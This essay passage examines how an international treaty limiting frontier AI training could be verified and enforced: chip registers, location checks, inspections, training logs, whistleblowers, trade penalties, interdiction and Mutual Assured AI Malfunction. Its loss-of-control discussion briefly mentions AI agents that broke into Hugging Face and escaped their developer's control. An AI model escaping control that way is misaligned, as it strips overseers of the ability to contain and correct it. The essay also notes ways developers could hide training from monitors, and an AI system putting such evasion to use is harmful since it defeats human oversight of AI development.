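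Electricity records offer a separate clue, because AI chips draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, cold stores and Bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for a rough search but found no published study of how often it wrongly flags other work as AI training. Power monitoring also requires help from the electricity company, and a site that generates its own power may have no such records.

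### Inspectors and cameras

Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is running a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Inspectors can at least enter the building, count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors also check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

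The staff required would rise steeply as the limit fell. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. If a team of five can make 40 visits a year and each site gets four, the agency would need up to about 660 inspectors to cover the sites above 10 megawatts, but up to 15,000 to cover all those above 0.1 megawatts.

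Occasional visits also leave sites unchecked for long periods, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would require continuous checks at every declared site. If these could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can determine what a running chip is doing, but the owner would also lose the chips' legal uses.

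### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow answer proves little, because the delay could come from the network rather than the distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is keeping the secret key inside the chip.

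Nvidia already sells chips that can do something similar. PC Guide reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from the delay when it communicates with the company's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. Customers install the software themselves, and it can't switch a chip off, according to TechSpot.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been voluntary. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person.

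Nvidia's requirement is the closest thing to a field trial of location checks, but it has produced no public evidence on how many diverted chips the software catches. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

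The US Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The department could require location signals, or only inspections or inventories. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice.

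The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

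Even a reliable location check would leave two large gaps in a treaty on training runs. The American bill covers only exported chips, so it could help find a developer in a haven but not one in the United States. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer can log in from another country.

### Records of what the chips do

Cloud providers can use billing records to estimate a customer's compute use, as Heim and colleagues explained. In tests with cooperative users, programs that also had data on power, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari therefore rates this method as ready for cooperative settings. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a developer splits a run among several providers.

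Inspectors could learn more if the developer kept a training log, saving a copy of the weights at regular intervals and recording the data used in between. They would repeat the training for randomly chosen intervals and compare the results with the saved weights. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals were false and a repeat always exposed a false record, 60 checks would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for the repeats. No existing system of this kind is both provably secure and practical for a frontier run, and none would detect a run on chips that the developer hadn't declared.

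Another idea is to have the chips count their own operations. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed these to help find faults, and Ansari doubts they would withstand tampering. He cites an estimate that better ones would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, a treaty signed at the end of 2026 could not rely on them before about 2032.

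Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to answer users' questions but not to exchange corrections in an ordinary large training run. Builders could do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the limits will become less useful if developers get better at training over slow connections.

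### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project can reveal its purpose, which satellite images can't. An agency could offer them a safe way to report it, a reward and, if necessary, asylum for their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a programme in which the American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

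Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a small project. If each employee has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance that at least one will report it is 87 percent with 200 employees and 18 percent with 20. Real employees influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a government that threatens their relatives could make a report much less likely.

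### False alarms and secrets

Even a detection method that wrongly flags only 5 percent of innocent sites would produce many false alarms if it covered enough sites. Among the world's data centres above 10 megawatts, it would produce 17 to 66. Among those above 0.1 megawatts, it would produce 500 to 1,500, perhaps to find a single violation. Inspectors could reduce the number by combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as satellite images and sales records.

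Some methods also expose far more than others.

| Method | Likely false alarms | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Clerical errors; scrapped chips that seem to be missing | Who buys chips, and how many |
| Satellite images and power data | Legal data centres, factories, Bitcoin mines | Building sites; electricity customers' records |
| Inspections | Spare chips or equipment moved for repair | Building layouts and possibly trade or military secrets |
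| Location checks | Network delays or faulty equipment | Roughly where each chip is |
| Workload records | Climate models and other large calculations | Patterns of use and sometimes code, data or weights |
| Whistleblowers | Mistaken or malicious reports | Internal plans and possibly the informant's identity |

Nvidia's customers have already noticed the burden of being wrongly suspected. A sales executive at one of its partners told Martin that honest, properly screened customers in Malaysia now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". His company is still willing to install the software if that helps customers get their chips.

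Governments that allow inspections risk exposing sensitive information. The same computers may hold medical records or military plans, and a rival's inspectors could use their visits to spy. Technology that reports only whether a run stayed below the limit would reduce this risk, but the versions that could withstand a hostile government are among the least developed. An oppressive government could also use a chip register to find and shut down independent researchers.

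### Research that needs little compute

MIRI's treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which can be harder to detect than a training run. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and Scher considers a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

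A good result in a small experiment doesn't always hold in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an agency could also concentrate on them and their employers. Scher's 28 suggestions include interviews, resident auditors, automatic reviews of code and monitoring software on work computers.

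These measures would intrude on ordinary scientific work much more than counting chips would. They would also produce false alarms that are hard to rule out, because the same technique can make a medical model cheaper and a dangerous one more capable. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors may have fewer people to interview and many more copies of software to find.

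### Cooperating states, indifferent havens and secret programmes

In a cooperating state, the government can order electricity companies and cloud providers to hand over their records, and inspectors can visit any suspicious site. A company might still hide a small run, but it would risk exposure by its suppliers, its staff and its own government. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP there reasonably well, provided most of the chips were in the register. Reassuring other governments without giving away the state's secrets would be harder.

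An indifferent haven would neither help inspectors nor help the developer hide. Satellites could probably find a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without the haven's permission. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP might not look unusual from above, so inspectors would depend on chip sellers, cloud companies and location checks. These could work well if the haven imported its chips after tracking began, but they would be much less useful if a developer had bought older chips from someone who kept no records.

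A state that hides its own programme can keep foreign aircraft away, generate electricity for the site and punish anyone who talks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one near the top of that range would be hard to conceal. A hundred thousand H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days, so a secret programme might match the largest known runs of 2025.

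Keeping such a programme close to the frontier would be much harder. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 1.4 million H100s and 2,000 megawatts, more than any single site now uses. Newer chips would reduce those figures, but the state would still have to obtain many of them without leaving a trail at the few companies that make them. China comes closest to being able to do this because of Huawei's chips. The United States could divert chips from its own companies, so other countries would have to rely on inspections there and on their intelligence services.

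## What can be done about states that refuse to join?

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a state that stays out breaks no promise by hosting a training run the members have forbidden. The members can offer it incentives to join, penalise it for staying out, or try to stop the run themselves. A small haven with one imported data centre is vulnerable to most of these methods, but the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute between them and can retaliate.

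### Paying states to join

States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer its members advanced chips, tested models or training for officials. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a partnership of governments and companies that would share frontier models with countries that can't build their own. It also suggests, more speculatively, that this access could persuade states to accept safety rules.

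The reward for a small haven needn't be large. Five thousand H100-equivalents would give a small country's universities and hospitals a lot of computing power. At the construction cost of the new Malaysian data centre, they would come to about $155 million, a tenth of the price of a cluster for a 2025-scale run.

However, a government could misuse the chips or models it received, and Ho and colleagues expect this risk to limit what a partnership can share. Members could instead keep the hardware and weights in their own data centres and offer access over the internet, which they could withdraw after a violation. Governments may value that offer less now, because the United States cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight in June 2026.

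Rewards can also encourage threats. If one government is paid after courting a reckless developer, others have a reason to do the same. Members can avoid this by giving every state that joins the same benefits, but that costs more.

The United States and China already have better models than a treaty could offer them, but China does want advanced American chips. The United States could relax its export controls if China accepted an inspected limit on its training runs. That restraint would be the most valuable thing China could offer the United States. Because the deal would strengthen its main rival, the United States would have to trust the inspections.

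### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined rewards with a penalty. In 1990 its richer members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and it has since received more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after asking for such help.

The penalty was a ban on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from them in 1990 and exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. Members also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it met the limits anyway.

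Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, and the world has stopped using about 98 percent of the chemicals it covers. It's hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992, and researchers often cite the threat to its exports as a reason. But the fund was attractive too, and American officials had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use even if nobody else did. Chemical companies had also found affordable substitutes, whereas no frontier developer has a comparable substitute for training large models.

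The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues includes trade bans on AI products and chips, similar to those in the Montreal Protocol, but hidden uses of AI would be harder to detect. In 1993 the protocol's members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with solvents, and decided that this was impractical. Customs officers would have the same difficulty identifying a medicine that a forbidden model had helped to design.

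### Tariffs and climate clubs

A penalty can cover more than the activity it is meant to stop. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) studies a tariff on everything that non-members sell to members of a climate agreement. Much as in the ten-state example, a country acting alone sets its carbon price at its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, so ten equal countries each set a tenth of the right price. Agreements without penalties barely help. In the paper's simplest model, ten identical countries form five separate pairs under such agreements, and the price reaches only a fifth of the right level.

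Nordhaus then built a computer model of 15 regions, each of which joins the club only if joining raises its national income. He tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined.

In one of his examples, the club's carbon price is $25 a tonne and the other rich countries have joined. The United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off joining if the tariff is 4 percent.

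| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | Tariff needed to get nearly all the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a carbon price of $100 a ton, cutting emissions costs so much that most regions would rather pay the tariff. A club with few members also has too little trade for its tariffs to put much pressure on outsiders. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if its requirements were too demanding. A tariff might persuade a government to license its developers, but probably not to give up a technology that it expects to determine who dominates the world.

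Two of Nordhaus's assumptions make the tariffs work especially well. First, he assumes that members gain from imposing them, because a small tariff pushes down the price of imports. In his model, a 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1 percent. This addresses Barrett's worry that members won't carry out a punishment that hurts them too. Second, he assumes that the treaty changes trade law so that non-members can't retaliate.

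The second assumption is reasonable for a small haven, which couldn't do much damage by retaliating. If it sold members $5 billion of goods a year, a 5 percent tariff would come to about $250 million, possibly more than its government gained from one data centre. But great powers do retaliate. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent within days, then lowered them in May without either conceding on the main issues.

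Nordhaus also warns that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage becomes unlimited. That omission matters more for AI, because one region outside the club might cause a catastrophe on its own.

### How the FATF's lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for that certification scheme, can't impose tariffs or fines, so it relies on banks to react to its lists.

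Assessors first check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. According to the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country faces a further review if, for example, it falls well short on 20 or more recommendations or scores low on six or more outcomes. It then has a year to improve. Since October 2024 the FATF (2024) has given priority to its own members, to most high-income countries, and to countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. This spares many poor countries whose banks pose little danger to other countries.

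If progress is too slow, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on its "grey list", which it updates three times a year. Its blacklist is for the most serious cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two. Grey-listing doesn't oblige banks to investigate every customer from a listed country more closely, as the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains, but many banks become more cautious anyway.

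*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. The paper uses data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a statistical method that chose relevant controls, such as interest rates and credit ratings, from 2,842 candidates.

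That figure probably overstates the effect of the announcement alone. Only 0.7 percent of the observations involved a grey-listing, and the estimate fell to 4.8 percent when Kida and Paetzold looked at a shorter period around each listing. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the drop at 1.3 to 2.6 percent. Their figure also measures something narrower, because they tried to separate the effect of formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation.

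A country with an annual GDP of $50 billion would receive $950 million less each quarter by Kida and Paetzold's estimate, and $160 million to $325 million less by Lagarda and Verastegui's. Not all of this is lost income, since some of the money would have been loans. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 percent of the drop reversed after a country left the list.

Most countries that the FATF lists make the required reforms. Of the 112 countries and territories it had publicly identified by October 2024, 85 had made those reforms and left the process, according to a FATF text reproduced in *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results don't show whether listing reduces money laundering. A haven could likewise pass a strong AI law and enforce it badly.

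### Could a list work for AI?

In an AI version, chip makers, cloud companies and insurers would take the place of banks. A warning might have more effect than it does in finance, because there are far fewer chip suppliers than banks for a haven to turn to.

The FATF's procedure would be too slow, though. According to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), the FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024 and removed it on October 30, 2026. A developer could have completed four six-month training runs in those 28 months. An AI agency would need to warn suppliers as soon as it had good evidence of a forbidden run, and leave legal reform for later.

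Large states are also much harder to blacklist. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, and confirmed in June 2026 that the suspension still stood (FATF, 2026). But it has not blacklisted Russia. In October 2024, China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected a Ukrainian proposal to do so, according to a Reuters report relayed by AML Intelligence (2024). Ukraine's Ministry of Finance acknowledged that consensus is hard to reach in such a broad organisation.

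The FATF has never listed the United States either, despite the failings it found there in 2016. It adopted a new evaluation of the country in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A bad result would probably harm the United States less than it would harm a small country, since foreign banks can't easily do without dollars. An AI list would have the same weakness, because the leading chip designers and cloud companies are American.

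### Collecting what a haven doesn't

Tax havens have a reason to refuse a common minimum tax, because low rates attract companies. The 15 percent minimum that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021 largely gets around this by letting other countries collect the difference when a haven taxes a company below that rate.

Suppose a German company's subsidiary makes €100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5 percent. The haven collects €5 million, and Germany can collect the missing €10 million from the parent company. If the parent's country doesn't, other participating countries where the group operates can divide the €10 million among themselves. Deductions for local wages and buildings reduce these amounts somewhat. The rules apply to groups with annual sales of at least €750 million.

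Because the company pays 15 percent in any case, the haven loses money by keeping its own rate low. Bermuda, where Nussbaum's imaginary AI firm had its holding company, introduced a 15 percent tax on such groups in 2025, as did the United Arab Emirates.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in January 2025. Dozens of countries still apply the tax, so a commentator in IPS Journal goes too far in writing that the effort "unravelled" as a result. But the withdrawal did win American companies a large exemption. Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that used the rules against American firms, and in June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, gave way and agreed that other countries would no longer collect the difference on American groups' low-taxed profits. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. American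 companies still have to pay a minimum tax where the host country itself charges one.

Governments could apply the same idea to AI supervision. If a haven didn't test a developer's models, the parent company's home country would have to test them. If that country didn't, any country where the company had customers or staff could require the tests and charge for them. The developer would gain little by moving to the haven, so lax supervision would attract less business there.

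But tax officials can collect money after a company has earned it, whereas safety inspectors need access before or during a training run, and only the haven can grant that access. The method would also miss a laboratory with no customers, and the United States could demand an exemption again.

### Stopping the chips on the way

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship without a flag, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles on their way to Yemen. They had legal grounds to board, but no law forbade the sale, so the United States let the delivery continue.

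President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative five months later. More than 100 governments have since endorsed its principles. They promise to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, to stop their own ships from carrying illegal weapons cargo, and to consider letting other countries board those ships. The initiative is not a treaty and creates no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas. The American boarding agreements with Panama and Liberia provide permission for some of these boardings.

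Its best-known success came in October 2003. Acting on American and British intelligence, Germany asked the owner of the *BBC China* to divert the ship to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts from Khan's network that were bound for Libya. Libya announced two months later that it would give up its nuclear programme, although it had started negotiating before the seizure. The governments involved might have cooperated without the initiative. They keep most such operations secret, so outsiders can't tell how much smuggling the initiative has prevented.

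To use interdiction against AI, governments would have to stop the chips before they reached the haven. A cluster of 50,000 H100s in eight-chip servers weighs about 800 tonnes, which eight large cargo aircraft could carry. Governments could refuse to let these aircraft fly over their territory or refuel there. But AI chips are ordinary commercial goods, so governments would first need to make the delivery illegal, such as through an export control or a Security Council embargo. They also couldn't intercept model weights sent over the internet.

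China has never joined the initiative and questions its legality. It makes some of its own AI chips, which don't have to cross a border. If a foreign navy boarded a Chinese ship without permission, the two countries could go to war. Interdiction would be even less useful against the United States, which controls the export of the best chips and has the world's most powerful navy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

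*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain the great powers themselves. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

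Their reasoning begins with a state that races to build a superintelligence. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other country. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project whichever outcome they expect, and the state, knowing this, may decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

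1. Spies read the developer's messages and find out what it is training.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training data, the weights or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power plants.
5. The attacker threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the fourth step is probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks would usually be enough. A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site also wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

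Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear to one another how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They also recommend inspections, so that a rival doesn't mistake a data centre that runs chatbots for a superintelligence project. A government can use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand these inspections. The same threat could help a treaty between the United States and China, which would otherwise have little means of making each other comply.

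### Would the threat of sabotage work?

The threat works only if a rival notices a dangerous project in time. A hidden site could escape detection, and a state might reach a dangerous capability through better algorithms rather than an enormous new data centre. Spies may learn more than satellites can show, but governments would then be making decisions about war based on evidence they couldn't fully share.

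Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because large training runs often break down on their own, as Meta's did. Hendrycks and colleagues think this unpredictability gives an attacker useful cover. But a state that blames a faulty chip for a sabotaged run won't be deterred from trying again, and one that wrongly blames a rival may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas an AI project becomes more capable gradually and may have ordinary commercial uses throughout. Each government would have to guess how much progress the other would tolerate before acting. Both could also have a reason to strike early, because waiting might let the rival's system become good enough to defend itself against sabotage.

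International law generally tolerates spying, but it prohibits most of the later steps, for the same reasons that apply to the military clause in MIRI's draft treaty. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, saying it was preventing an Iraqi bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq responded by secretly expanding its weapons programme. After the strikes on Iran in 2025, inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium. An attack can therefore destroy a facility but leave other governments knowing less about what the country does next.

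A small haven would find it hard to retaliate, so sabotaging its data centre would be less likely to start a major war. But the sabotage would be harder to justify, because the members could usually cut off the haven's chips, cloud services or trade first. Sabotage is one of the few methods that might work against the United States or China, but it could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

### The case for resilience

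In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands will fail, because too many people know how to build the models and training keeps getting cheaper. Enforcement would therefore become steadily more intrusive. They also warn that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many organisations will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all.

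Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make societies resilient, so that people can prevent or recover from harm even when someone has a dangerous model. An email filter can block a fraudulent message without knowing which model wrote it. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Laboratories that make DNA to order can refuse to produce the genes of a dangerous virus. A country can start these measures without asking a haven to change its laws or China to accept inspectors.

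A state benefits directly from its own precautions, which makes free riding less tempting. But resilience doesn't remove the dilemma in the ten-state example. Suppose better defences halve the damage, so that each state loses 3 instead of 6 for every developer. If all ten states host, each ends at −20 instead of −50. But each state now gains 7 instead of 4 by hosting, so a larger penalty is needed to deter it. Hosting benefits the world as a whole only if defences reduce each state's loss to less than 1.

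Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defences can achieve this for the worst dangers. They argue that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Covid-19 pandemic gives some support to the first claim. Scientists developed vaccines in record time, but the first mass vaccinations began in December 2020, eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. By then, more than a million people had died. As for cyberattacks, power companies and hospitals often keep equipment for decades and can't safely shut it down whenever someone finds a flaw.

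Resilience is least convincing as an answer to a permanent loss of control, because societies could not recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this scenario is speculative. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and keep people in charge of important decisions, which would give societies time to notice problems and respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got beyond their developer's control before anyone had adopted them, but the companies contained that incident.

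Defences against cyberattacks are worth building even if a treaty succeeds, because older and openly published models can already help attackers. Some of the best defences against engineered diseases depend on cooperation between countries, as a treaty does. If one country's DNA laboratories accept any order, a terrorist can buy from them and avoid the careful screening everywhere else.
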